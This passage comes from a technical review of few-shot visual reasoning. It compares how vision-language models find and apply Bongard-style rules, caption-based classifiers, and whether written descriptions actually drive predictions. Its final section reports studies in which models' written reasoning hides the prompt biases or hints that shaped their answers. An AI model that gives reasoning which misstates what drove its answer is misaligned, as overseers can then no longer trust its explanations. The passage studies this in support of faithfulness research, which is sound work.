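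Their system searched this language by Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours short rules. A rule has a likelihood of zero unless it separates the two sides perfectly and the images contain every kind of shape it mentions. If no image contains a triangle, the system rejects "there is a circle or a triangle", because Bongard would have drawn a triangle if his rule involved one. The size principle assumes that examples are random members of a concept, but Bongard chose his examples to communicate a rule.

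Depeweg and colleagues tested 39 of the 100 problems and judged that the system had solved 35. They left out the other 61 because the system's language could not express a reasonable solution. Even for the problems they kept, the language had a limited vocabulary. It had no word for quadrangles, so when the problem was "triangles" against "quadrangles", the system found the rule that the shapes on the right have more corners. For "a triangle inside a circle", it could express only that a triangle is inside something.

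### Stating a rule and choosing it from a list

A vision-language model can write its rules in English, so it doesn't have this restriction. Wüst and colleagues showed eight such models all twelve diagrams of each problem and asked them to state the rule for each side. They also asked the models to choose the right pair of rules from a list of either all 100 solutions or only ten. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100, averaged over three attempts, for the four models that did best at stating the rules.

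| Model | States the rule | Chooses from 100 | Chooses from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |

Choosing from a list removes the need to propose a rule, but o1 still failed on 43 problems when the list contained all 100 solutions. It must often have misread the diagrams or misjudged which rule fitted them. The high scores with ten choices overstate how well models recognize the right rule, because a model can often find it by eliminating nine unrelated ones.

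Wüst and colleagues also gave problems 2 to 100 to 20 people recruited online. The best of them solved 68, and Langenfeld and colleagues put the average at about 47. This average probably understates what people can do, because participants spent an average of only 49 seconds on a problem before skipping it. They solved about 20 of the first 49 problems, whereas five participants in an earlier laboratory study, who had to wait two minutes before they could skip, averaged 42 of the same 49.

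People and models also found different problems difficult. o1 failed to solve 31 problems that most participants solved, but it solved 16 that most participants did not. In problem 8, the shapes on one side are all at the right of the frame and those on the other side are at the left. Eighteen of the 20 people solved it, but all eight models failed on every attempt. Models did worst on spatial problems, and each solved less than a quarter of them. On problems about geometric concepts such as convexity, o1 solved about 77 per cent, while people averaged 54 per cent.

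### Stating a rule without being able to apply it

In a third task, Wüst and colleagues asked each model for 20 possible rules, which didn't have to be true. o1 suggested the right rule for 72 problems, but it had solved only 44 when asked for a single answer, where a problem counted as solved if two of three attempts succeeded. So for at least 28 problems, o1 could suggest the right rule but did not reliably give it as its answer. With 20 guesses per problem, some of the right suggestions may have been lucky, but a system that tested each suggestion might still identify many of the right rules.

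Such a test only works if the system can apply a rule to an image. Wüst and colleagues checked this by giving the models the true concepts for a problem and asking which one applied to each diagram, shown on its own. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve diagrams correctly for only 30 problems. Of the 44 problems o1 had solved, it also suggested the right rule and classified every diagram correctly for only 14.

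A model that classified each diagram correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve diagrams right in only 28 per cent of problems. But some of the tested models' errors were systematic. When asked which way a spiral turned, Claude and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for almost every diagram. In another problem, the models had to say whether a small circle was to the left or right of a notch in a shape, as seen from inside the shape. Their answers depended mostly on whether the circle was in the left or right half of the picture.

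A model can find a rule without being able to apply it. Wüst and colleagues suggest that this happens because models infer a likely rule from the images as a whole, without checking it against each one. A model can also misread a few diagrams and still find the rule if the others show a clear enough pattern, but a classifier labeling a single query image has no other images to make up for a misreading.

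### Writing programs with adjustable numbers

Langenfeld and colleagues built a system that proposes several rules and tests each one, using programs where it can. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model sees all twelve diagrams and proposes 12 rules. For six of them, its prompt includes the solutions to the three preceding problems, because Bongard's sequence introduces concepts gradually. For the other six, the prompt includes the solutions to three random problems, which makes the proposals more varied.
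2. To test a rule, the system holds out one diagram from each side. The model receives the other ten with their labels, the rule, and a worked program for a similar rule, then writes ten programs that sort images.
3. The model can leave numbers in a program open, giving only a range for each. The system fits them to the ten labelled diagrams in 15 steps of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the scores of the values tried so far to choose the next one.
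4. If a program still makes mistakes, the model revises it once and the system fits its numbers again.
5. If the best programs sort at least 90 per cent of the labelled diagrams correctly, they vote on the two held-out diagrams.
6. If no program reaches 90 per cent, the vision-language model labels the held-out diagrams itself, with the labelled ones in its prompt.

The system uses these tests to select the best proposed rule. To measure only how well it classifies images, Langenfeld and colleagues skip the first step and supply the true rule.

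Problem 11, which contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, shows how the fitting works. A program could measure each shape's circularity, which is 4π times its area divided by the square of its perimeter. Circularity is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. The program would call a shape elongated if its circularity is below an adjustable threshold *t*.

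In a made-up example, the five elongated training shapes have circularities of 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.55, and the five compact ones have 0.68, 0.72, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.95. With *t* = 0.45, the program misses three elongated shapes and scores 0.7. With *t* = 0.75, it wrongly calls two compact shapes elongated and scores 0.8. With *t* = 0.60, it sorts all ten correctly.

Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.68 fits these examples equally well, so they don't determine how to label a new shape with a circularity of 0.62. The program's use of "elongated" can also differ from the word's ordinary meaning. A compact shape with a ragged outline has a long perimeter, so its circularity may be low enough for the program to label it elongated.

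The system's final rule for problem 11 was that the shapes are "longer in one dimension than the other", which both human raters accepted. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without the system, it proposed a rule about rotational symmetry, which one rater rejected.

### How much the programs help

The table gives the proportion of held-out diagrams that Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified correctly when it had the true rule. Guessing would score 0.5.

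| Type of problem | Model labels directly | Programs only | Programs, then model if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.904 | 0.858 | 0.919 |
| Number | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.833 |
| Sameness | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Size | 0.972 | 0.931 | 0.958 |
| Spatial | 0.744 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| All problems | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.865 |

Programs did better on spatial problems, where exact measurement helps, and worse on number problems. Langenfeld and colleagues explain that many number problems require dividing each image into its own set of parts, which is hard to program. The combined system was the most accurate overall, but its three-point lead is modest given that the diagrams come from only 100 problems. With GPT-4o, direct labelling scored 0.775, programs alone 0.727 and the combination 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well a model writes programs.

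When the system had to find the rule itself, it solved 51 of the 99 problems numbered 2 to 100 with Claude, compared with 44 for Claude alone. With GPT-4o, it solved 31, compared with 24 for GPT-4o alone. A rule counted as correct only if two human judges both accepted it. Langenfeld and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first system to exceed average human accuracy on these problems. That average, 47, comes from online participants, many of whom skipped problems quickly.

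The improvement with Claude is also less certain than it appears from the totals. In the lists of rules published by Langenfeld and colleagues, which cover the first 91 problems, the system solved 12 that Claude missed when used by itself, but missed six that Claude solved by itself. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Inconsistent marking may have added to the uncertainty. For problem 84, both versions stated that a square is at the outside of an arrangement of circles rather than in its centre. The raters accepted this rule when Claude gave it on its own, but one of them rejected it when the full system gave it.

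Langenfeld and colleagues also tested for memorisation by swapping the two sides. With the true rule supplied, Claude's accuracy went from 0.835 to 0.838 and GPT-4o's from 0.775 to 0.771, so the models had not simply memorised which diagrams belong on which side. But this test can't show whether they had memorised the rules, because both versions of the prompt contained the rule. The models could still have recalled some of the 51 solutions from training data, though all eight models in the earlier study failed problem 8, which suggests that such recall is at least unreliable.

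### Where the examples get past the rule

In step 6, the model can bypass the rule by comparing the held-out diagrams directly with the examples. If it sorts the images well from the examples alone, a poor rule may receive a good score, and this can change the system's choice of rule. For problem 88, the system selected "The arrangement must maintain symmetry or balance in the overall design", which is too vague to be much use for sorting images.

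Even when a program works, its labels depend on more than the English rule. As in the text-based searches, the model sees the examples while it writes the program, and here the fitting step also adds numbers taken from them. Two support sets could both lead to the rule "elongated" but produce thresholds of 0.60 and 0.65, which would give different labels to the shape with a circularity of 0.62. The bottleneck is the program with its fitted numbers, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the English rule governs the predictions.

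### Photographs and written captions

Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether models do better when Bongard-style problems use photographs. They took 100 problems each from Bongard HOI, which shows people interacting with objects, such as swinging a tennis racket, and Bongard-OpenWorld, which covers a wider range of everyday concepts. They also built Bongard-RWR, whose 60 problems express Bongard's abstract concepts in photographs, for example by showing one real object above another.

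When shown all the images at once, the best model stated the right rule for 17 of Bongard's 100 problems, 35 of the HOI problems and 40 of the OpenWorld problems. But on Bongard-RWR, the best score was only 5 out of 60, while people averaged 39. The models' difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the abstract concepts, not the style of the drawings.

Most of the stronger models did better when they first described each image separately and then inferred the rule from the descriptions alone. The best scores rose to 21 on Bongard's problems, 45 on HOI, 57 on OpenWorld and 13 on Bongard-RWR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 10 to 53 on OpenWorld. Captions lose detail, but describing one picture at a time may have been easier for these models than keeping track of twelve. Describing pairs of images, one from each side, worked less well, even though people often compare the sides directly.

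The OpenWorld results also show that a model can classify images much better than it can state the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned two new photographs to the correct sides 96 per cent of the time, but Claude's best score for writing the rule in the three main conditions was 53 out of 100, and Gemini's was 32. Classification is easier, because guessing would succeed half the time and surface similarities may be enough. Even so, a classifier that had to rely on these models' written rules would probably lose a lot of accuracy.

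### Using a logic program to find the rule

Misread images are also a problem when a computer does the reasoning. Inductive logic programming methods search for a logical rule that, combined with known facts, covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Depeweg and colleagues mention an older system of this kind that solved 41 Bongard problems, but only because researchers had translated the images into formulas by hand.

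*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILP-CoT, a system that uses a multimodal language model to translate images into facts. The model first lists facts about each image, such as that a dog has golden fur. It then proposes rules, but the system keeps only their form. If the model wrongly proposes "dogs are blue", the system keeps "? are ?", and the logic program fills in the blanks from the listed facts to produce, for example, "cats are yellow". Fixing the form leaves far fewer rules to search. If no rule fits, the model rechecks individual facts and the search restarts.

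Peng and colleagues tested ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes sorted by hidden rules such as "contains a grey sphere and a red cube". The training images contain misleading patterns that the test images lack, such as large cubes always being grey. With a small model, Qwen-7B, ILP-CoT classified 81.9 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 51.6 per cent when the model predicted directly. A version with similar steps but no logic program scored 35.9 per cent, because the model wrote long, cluttered rules and then had trouble applying them.

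ILP-CoT also lost accuracy when the language model applied a correct rule to a new image, and misreading images remained a major source of error. NEUMANN, a competing logic-based system, scored 97.4 per cent with a vision component trained on this kind of scene and 68.2 per cent without that training.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o images that a user had liked or disliked and asked for the rule behind the preference. With three liked images, human raters judged 31 per cent of the model's direct answers completely correct. The figure fell to 12 per cent when three disliked images were added, although these should have helped by excluding rules that were too broad. ILP-CoT reached 64 per cent with the same six images. Negative examples seem to help only if the system checks its rules against them. But ILP-CoT was not tested with liked images alone, so its lead can't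 be attributed entirely to its use of the disliked ones.

### Rules that must produce new scenes

Another way to test whether a system can use a rule is to ask it to produce new examples. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) built 108,797 Bongard-style problems from computer-generated scenes. Each rule has software that checks whether a scene satisfies it, so they can mark new scenes automatically. Their method, also called RuleForge, trains a small vision-language model to recognise and explain rules, then to write programs that draw scenes. In the last stage, it rewards the model for programs whose scenes pass the check.

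The models normally receive the true rule before they write a program, which separates applying a rule from finding it. The table gives percentages first for familiar rules, which RuleForge had trained its models on, and then for combinations of those rules that were new to the models, such as a rule about number joined to a rule about position. The last column is the share of scenes that passed the check.

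| Model | Chooses the rule from a list | States the rule | Draws correct scenes from the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, without training on the task | 68.8 / 84.1 | 21.3 / 5.3 | 85.4 / 83.4 |
| UniLIP-3B, before training | 64.1 / 37.6 | 4.8 / 0.2 | 2.9 / 0.0 |
| UniLIP-3B, after training | 85.0 / 66.0 | 24.6 / 16.5 | 71.0 / 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training | 87.3 / 58.7 | 38.3 / 1.7 | 61.2 / 34.5 |

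GPT-6-Sol could usually choose the right rule and turn a written rule into correct scenes, but it rarely stated the rule unaided. For the new combinations, it chose the right rule 84.1 per cent of the time but stated it correctly only 5.3 per cent of the time. Each of these rules has two parts, so a model might identify the right option from one part and still omit the other when writing its own answer. Another language model marked the written rules and agreed with people 94 per cent of the time. Even a few wrongly rejected answers would change such a low score by a large proportion, but they could not close a gap of almost 80 points.

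Xu and colleagues also had UniLIP-3B write programs from the rules it had inferred. In a sample of 1,000 problems with familiar rules, 79.4 per cent of scenes were correct when the model was given the true rule, compared with 38.7 per cent when it used its own. For new combinations, the shares were 50.1 and 21.2 per cent. Wrong rules therefore caused much of the loss, but with new combinations the model still drew about half the scenes incorrectly when given the true rule.

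Drawing from a rule doesn't test whether a model can recognise the rule in someone else's picture, and these results come from a different set of problems, so they don't rule out the perceptual errors that Wüst and colleagues found. The 43 problems solved by o1 and the 51 solved with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reflect much older models, so they don't show how a current frontier model would do on Bongard's original hundred.

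## Do large pretrained models remove the accuracy cost?

The accuracy loss has so far been measured mostly in small networks. On Birds, L3 scored 7.3 points below LSL, which uses language only in training, and some of L3's descriptions were wrong. Large pretrained models write better descriptions and interpret text more accurately, so they could narrow this gap. But pretraining also improves classifiers that work directly from images, so the gap narrows only if the text-based classifiers improve more.

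### Using text and images together

A hybrid classifier avoids depending on text alone by keeping the image features as well. In LIDE, the hybrid that Nishida and colleagues built for Birds, a decoder writes a caption for each photograph, and BERT, a pretrained language model, encodes the caption. Another network converts the result into a list of 1,600 numbers, the same length as the list of image features. LIDE then combines the two lists:

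combined features = *a* × image features + (1 − *a*) × text features

A small layer sets *a*, between 0 and 1, separately for each photograph, so LIDE can rely less on a caption that seems uninformative. LIDE then classifies with the combined features as an ordinary prototype network does. The table gives accuracy with one photograph per species.

| Version of LIDE | Accuracy on Birds |
|---|---|
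| Text only | 49.6 |
| Images only | 62.2 |
| Images only, with captions used in training | 63.1 |
| Images and generated captions | 67.5 |
| Images and captions written by people | 73.1 |
| Images and captions of random photographs | 58.9 |

LIDE became more accurate when it added text to the image features, but text alone scored 12.6 points lower than images alone. That gap may be overstated, because training the text-only version was unstable. Pretraining BERT added little to the combined version's score, which was still 66.4 per cent when BERT started from random weights.

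For each photograph, Nishida and colleagues chose whichever of ten human-written captions was closest to LIDE's own. This was meant to imitate a user correcting the generated text, and it added 5.5 points. However, these captions describe individual photographs, apparently including the query photographs. A person who notes that the query bird has a yellow crown has already identified a feature that the classifier would have to detect itself if people described only the support set.

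Removing the colour from the photographs cut the image-only version's accuracy from 62.2 to 38.0 per cent, and that of LIDE with human captions from 78.1 to 59.8. (The paper doesn't explain why the starting score here is 78.1 and not 73.1.) The workers had seen the birds in colour, so their captions restored information that the grey photographs lacked.

Nishida and colleagues also tested which of 68 bird attributes a simple classifier could recover from each kind of feature. Image features were significantly better for 43 attributes and text features for 17. Those 17 included black or white plumage and spotted patterns, which are hard to see in 84-by-84-pixel images. This helps explain why the hybrid outperformed both of its parts.

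### Better captions

Udo and Koshinaka used text alone, but with much stronger captioners. Their systems sorted disaster photographs into seven types, as described earlier, and also rated damage on a three-level scale. The table compares four sources of text with ViT-Base, their most accurate image classifier.

| System | Type of disaster | Severity of damage |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, from the image | 84.2 | 79.0 |
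| Text from an older, small captioner | 42.4 | 55.1 |
| Text from BLIP | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Text from BLIP-2 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Text from CLIP Interrogator | 85.1 | 79.9 |

On both tasks, better captioners closed most of the gap, and CLIP Interrogator's text gave a lead of about one point. But the text classifier learned from thousands of photographs for each task, so these are not few-shot results. A few-shot bottleneck must also find what several photographs have in common, which is harder than describing a single photograph, as each caption does here.

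The text-based systems also benefited from much more pretraining. BLIP-2's image encoder alone has about a billion parameters, many times more than ViT-Base. CLIP Interrogator appears to use CLIP to choose the phrases it adds to a caption from BLIP. Its text, which may partly be a private code, therefore contains some of the information in CLIP's image features. A classifier fitted directly to those features might have done even better, but Udo and Koshinaka did not try one.

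With captions from BLIP-2 or CLIP Interrogator, a suitably weighted average of the outputs of ViT-Base and the text classifier was more accurate than either classifier alone. As with LIDE, text and images seem to lead to different mistakes.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to standard photograph datasets. For most of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, writes five captions per image. Software then replaces any category name with a phrase such as "the object", so that the captions don't give away the answer. A text classifier scores the categories for each caption, and the system averages those scores. The table compares this system with HybridCBM, which maps image features to a list of concepts and predicts from those.

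| Dataset | Captions only | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Birds, all 200 species | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| Food-101 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Flowers-102 | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 83.7 |

Captions were slightly better for food and much worse for flowers, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the categories. Cagliyan and colleagues warn that the differences are hard to interpret because the systems they compare use different image models. The caption-based system also learns from full training sets, so its results are not few-shot.

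### Evolving a list of attributes

LLM-Mutate, by Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024), in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, is closer to L3 because it writes a description for each category and classifies from that. The description is a list of attributes, and CLIP measures how well each attribute matches an image. A category's score is the average over its list:

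*f_c*(*x*) = average of CLIP's score for (*d*, *x*), over the attributes *d* listed for category *c*

The image goes to the category with the highest score. To find good lists, LLM-Mutate works like this:

1. It fills a bank with candidate classifiers, each of which has one list of random attributes per category.
2. It draws several classifiers from the bank, with chances that depend on how well each one labels the training images.
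3. For each category, it shows the language model Llama 2 the lists from these classifiers, ordered from worst to best, and asks for a new list.
4. It puts the new list into each of the drawn classifiers in turn, tests them on the training images, and adds the best to the bank.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the results stop improving, then uses the best classifier in the bank.

Llama 2 receives no images or category names, so its only information about the images is which lists scored better. The first stage, which lasts 200 rounds, looks for attributes that separate each category from all the others, including unrelated ones. This gives the search attributes that roughly describe the right kind of thing before the second stage looks for what distinguishes similar categories. For the shrub greenleaf manzanita, the search eventually dropped the colour green because the related shrubs also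 have green leaves.

Chiquier and colleagues tested LLM-Mutate on five groups of similar species, such as lichens and wild grasses, with five or six species in each. They also tested it on two sets of invented objects, generated by an image model from meaningless words. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, with the five species groups averaged.

| Method | Species | Invented objects, set 1 | Invented objects, set 2 |
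|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | 27.9 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| Category names with attributes from GPT-3 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| Text tokens fitted by gradient descent | 24.7 | 16.7 | 55.6 |
| LLM-Mutate, one earlier list in each prompt | 32.3 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| LLM-Mutate, ten earlier lists in each prompt | 50.1 | 79.2 | 59.4 |

Guessing among five species would score about 20 per cent. The search clearly benefits from comparing earlier lists, since species accuracy drops by almost 18 points when Llama 2 is given only one. The scores for individual groups of five species are less certain. They are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests test sets of about 50 images and a margin of error of up to 14 points.

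None of these results measures how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, because every method in the table gives CLIP some form of text. The first two methods also don't learn from the training images. The missing comparison is with a classifier that uses the same training images and CLIP's image features but no text, such as one that averages the features for each category.

The lists can also show where a score comes from. Squirreltail was the only grass in its group that commonly grows in dry places, and the attributes that LLM-Mutate found for it were names of desert plants. These attributes probably helped identify the squirreltail photographs by their surroundings rather than by the grass itself.

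### Stating the rule before answering

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, trained a vision-language model to state the rule behind its examples before answering. Their method, ERIM, uses problems that cannot be solved without examples, such as two numbers with an unknown operation between them.

To produce training data, Li and colleagues replaced the images with detailed captions and had a larger language model infer the rule from them. They kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer and stated the right rule, then edited out any mention of captions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on this reasoning along with direct answers and text-only problems. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers in the required format.

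The table compares ERIM with simpler ways of training the same model. The first column covers all eight tasks. In the last column, the model has to learn made-up names for categories of photographs.

| Training | All tasks | Clock | Unknown operation | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 43.6 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| Direct answers | 60.1 | 40.2 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 68.2 | 77.4 | 87.6 | 77.9 |
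| ERIM | 72.3 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 74.8 |

ERIM had the best average, but reinforcement learning alone did slightly better on the clock task, where the model has to work out a hidden calculation. Both models reason in writing before they answer, and both are prompted to infer the rule. ERIM's four-point lead therefore shows the value of training on good examples of rule-finding, not the effect of stating a rule.

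Learning made-up names is the task most like few-shot image classification, and both simpler kinds of training beat ERIM on it. The averages in the last column include a setting with no examples, where every model scored zero. The model trained on direct answers scored 98.5 per cent with one example and 99.7 with five, while ERIM scored 83.7 and 96.2. Writing out a rule may add little when the model can match the photographs visually.

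Asking a model to state a rule before answering can reduce accuracy if the model hasn't learned to find one. On five of the eight tasks, the untrained model averaged 40.3 per cent when told to state the rule first and 59.9 per cent when it answered directly. On the other three, stating the rule first raised the average from 32.8 to 40.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues write the answer as a function of the rule and the query alone, which would make ERIM a language bottleneck. In practice, the model gets the support images and the query in one prompt and writes its rule and answer in a single response, so it can answer from the support images without relying on the rule. ERIM's results show that learning to state a rule can help a model that still has the support images, but they don't show how well it would do without them.

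### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the cost of the bottleneck, researchers would have to give the same pretrained model the same problems with and without access to the support images. Five versions would separate the main effects:

| Version | What the model has besides the query image |
|---|---|
| Direct | the support images |
| Bottleneck | the description it wrote from the support images |
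| Both | the support images and that description |
| True description | the correct description |
| Neither | nothing |

The cost is the direct version's accuracy minus the bottleneck version's. It combines two effects:

direct − bottleneck = (both − bottleneck) − (both − direct)

The first bracket is the accuracy the model loses when it predicts without the support images, and the second is the accuracy it gains from writing a description. Suppose the direct version scores 80 per cent, the version with both images and description scores 86, and the bottleneck version scores 78. The bottleneck version is only 2 points below the direct version because the 6 points gained from writing a description partly offset the 8 points lost by removing the images. ERIM's experiments provide evidence only about the second bracket.

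The bottleneck version has to label the query in a new conversation that contains only the description and the query, so that it can't use the support images. If it tests ten candidate descriptions, the direct version should get similar compute, perhaps by voting over ten answers. Any extra training should also be the same for both.

The version with neither labelled images nor a description shows how much the model already knows. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), a vision-language model classified objects cut out of larger pictures. On four datasets of similar-looking categories, it did almost as well with only the category names as with the names and five labelled examples of each. On LIVECell, which was less familiar to the model, accuracy with names alone was close to chance. A comparison on the first four datasets could find no loss of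 accuracy only because the model hardly needed the labelled examples.

Hiding the category names reduces this problem. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an early finding that CLIP classified as well from names alone as a linear probe did from four labelled images per category. A description that names the species would therefore add far more knowledge than the support images contain. In the experiment with cut-out objects, accuracy on those four datasets was about the same or higher when arbitrary group labels replaced the names, so the model could also match the objects visually from the images.

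The test needs many problems to detect a small drop in accuracy. If only one of the direct and bottleneck versions is right on a fifth of the queries, a test with 1,000 independent queries measures the difference in accuracy with a margin of error of almost 3 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take nearly 2,000 queries. The test should also include varied categories. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) compared text prompts with example images using the same pretrained encoders, and found that some categories were easier to recognise from text and others from images. As with LIDE, combining the two worked best.

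Two experiments meet part of this standard, with opposite results. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the clock task and a similar arithmetic task. The model averaged 44.8 per cent when it answered from the images with a general instruction, 78.3 per cent when the question hinted at the task, and 99.8 per cent when it transcribed the images before answering.

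Text clearly helped here, but the transcripts recorded each example separately, so the model never had to fit the rule into one description. The tasks also depend on numbers, which are easy to write down. Part of the gap arose because the model used example images poorly. After Shabtay and colleagues trained it on other problems whose rules it could learn only from such images, its average on the two tasks without transcription rose from 44.8 to about 76 per cent.

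The other experiment, described earlier, is Akinwande and colleagues' comparison of CLIP prompts with a linear probe. Both methods used the same pretrained model and training images, and the prompts were 10 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Some of that loss may come from the simple search that built the prompts. A current language model would probably write better descriptions, but the linear probe made so few errors on CIFAR-10 that better descriptions could hardly beat it.

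## Does the description cause the prediction?

A classifier that predicts from text can be accurate even when its description misrepresents how it reached its answers. The description is causally faithful only if editing it changes the predictions accordingly, however plausible it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. They imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached those answers.

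Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. The warning applies to language bottlenecks, although the design does guarantee something.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

A classifier with a language bottleneck makes its predictions according to this formula:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *S*) = Σ *q*(*w* | *S*) × *f*(*y* | *x*, *w*), summed over the possible descriptions *w*

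Here *q*(*w* | *S*) is the probability that the proposer, together with any search, selects the description *w* given the support set *S*. The interpreter then assigns the label *y* to the query image *x* with probability *f*(*y* | *x*, *w*).

Suppose the system infers "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" 70 per cent of the time and "there is a red circle" the other 30 per cent. The query image shows a red circle to the right of a blue square. If the interpreter gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 under the longer description and 0.9 under the shorter one, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34.

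Once the system has settled on a description, the support images have no further effect. With "there is a red circle", the probability of "yes" is 0.9 whichever four images led to that sentence:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *w*, *S*) = *f*(*y* | *x*, *w*)

The description can cause the prediction whether or not the proposer based it on the example images. The proposer might write "red circle" because all four images contain one, or because the phrase was common in its training captions. The interpreter might also treat "to the left of" as "near", or check the query image only for a red circle, a shortcut that would usually give the correct label on ShapeWorld.

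An interpreter that ignored the description would still satisfy the formula, since *f*(*y* | *x*, *w*) would be the same for every *w*. A balanced test on new concepts should detect this.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a language model's written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer, complete if the prompt adds no further relevant information, and necessary if altering the reasoning alters the answer. None of these implies the others. A language bottleneck makes the description complete with respect to the support set, because nothing else from the support set reaches the interpreter. But the description may not be sufficient, since the proposer could write something as vague as "there are some shapes", or necessary, since the interpreter could ignore it.

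### Stating a rule with the examples in view

When a system can still see the examples as it states a rule, as ERIM can, the rule is no longer guaranteed to include everything the prediction depends on. Li and colleagues compared four models on two benchmarks and found that those that stated the right rule more often also answered correctly more often. They take this as evidence that better rules lead to better answers. However, a model that recognises the content of images better would do better on both measures even if it never used its own rule.

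The same correlation can arise within a single model because some problems are easier than others. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model states the right rule for 90 per cent of these and answers 90 per cent correctly. On the hard half, it states the right rule for 20 per cent and answers 50 per cent correctly. Even if the stated rule has no influence on the answer within either half, the model will answer correctly on 83 per cent of the problems where it states the right rule and on only 54 per cent of the others. ERIM's training may strengthen this correlation, because its worked examples of reasoning all contained both the right rule and the right answer.

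Models' written reasoning also often omits what led to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that language models justified answers influenced by a bias in the prompt without mentioning the bias. It also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

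*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended this work to models that accept images. The models rarely mentioned subtle biases in the images, but mentioned explicit biases in the text more often. Support images could easily contain a subtle cue, such as a shared background. Some models also reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer, so a model can state the right rule without following it.

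Later results vary widely between models. Jia and colleagues selected questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. Results also depend on how the reasoning is judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7 per cent of models' reasoning was classified as faithful under one method and 82.6 per cent under another.

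Acknowledging a hint also differs from depending on the written reasoning, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) points out. A model could truthfully report that it followed a hint even if the written report had no effect on its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

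Researchers have to change the text to measure how much a prediction depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often removing a step from a model's reasoning changed its answer. On reviews that mixed praise with criticism, this happened in 28 to 35 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, it happened in at least 66 per cent of cases on every task. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied models whose reasoning combines text with visual information. Changing the text altered their answers significantly, but changing the visual part made almost no difference. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each system.

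Removing text can also be a misleading test, partly because a model may work out the same answer again from the prompt. Jia and colleagues blocked the model's access to its reasoning when it answered and measured how much its probabilities changed. The probabilities changed less for Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints more often, so this measure ranked the two models in the opposite order from the judges.

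### Testing a classifier by changing its description

A more informative test replaces the description with one that implies different answers. An experimenter keeps the classifier and the query images fixed and makes one change at a time:

1. Replace the description with one from another problem. The classifier should now accept images that fit the new description and reject those that don't.
2. Change one attribute, such as "left" to "right". Labels should change only for images where that attribute matters.
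3. Paraphrase the description without changing its meaning. The labels should stay the same.
4. Restore the original description and remove the support images. The labels should again stay the same.

In a system that searches for its rule, the experimenter has to make the first three changes after the search. Otherwise, the search may discard the altered description because it doesn't fit the support set.

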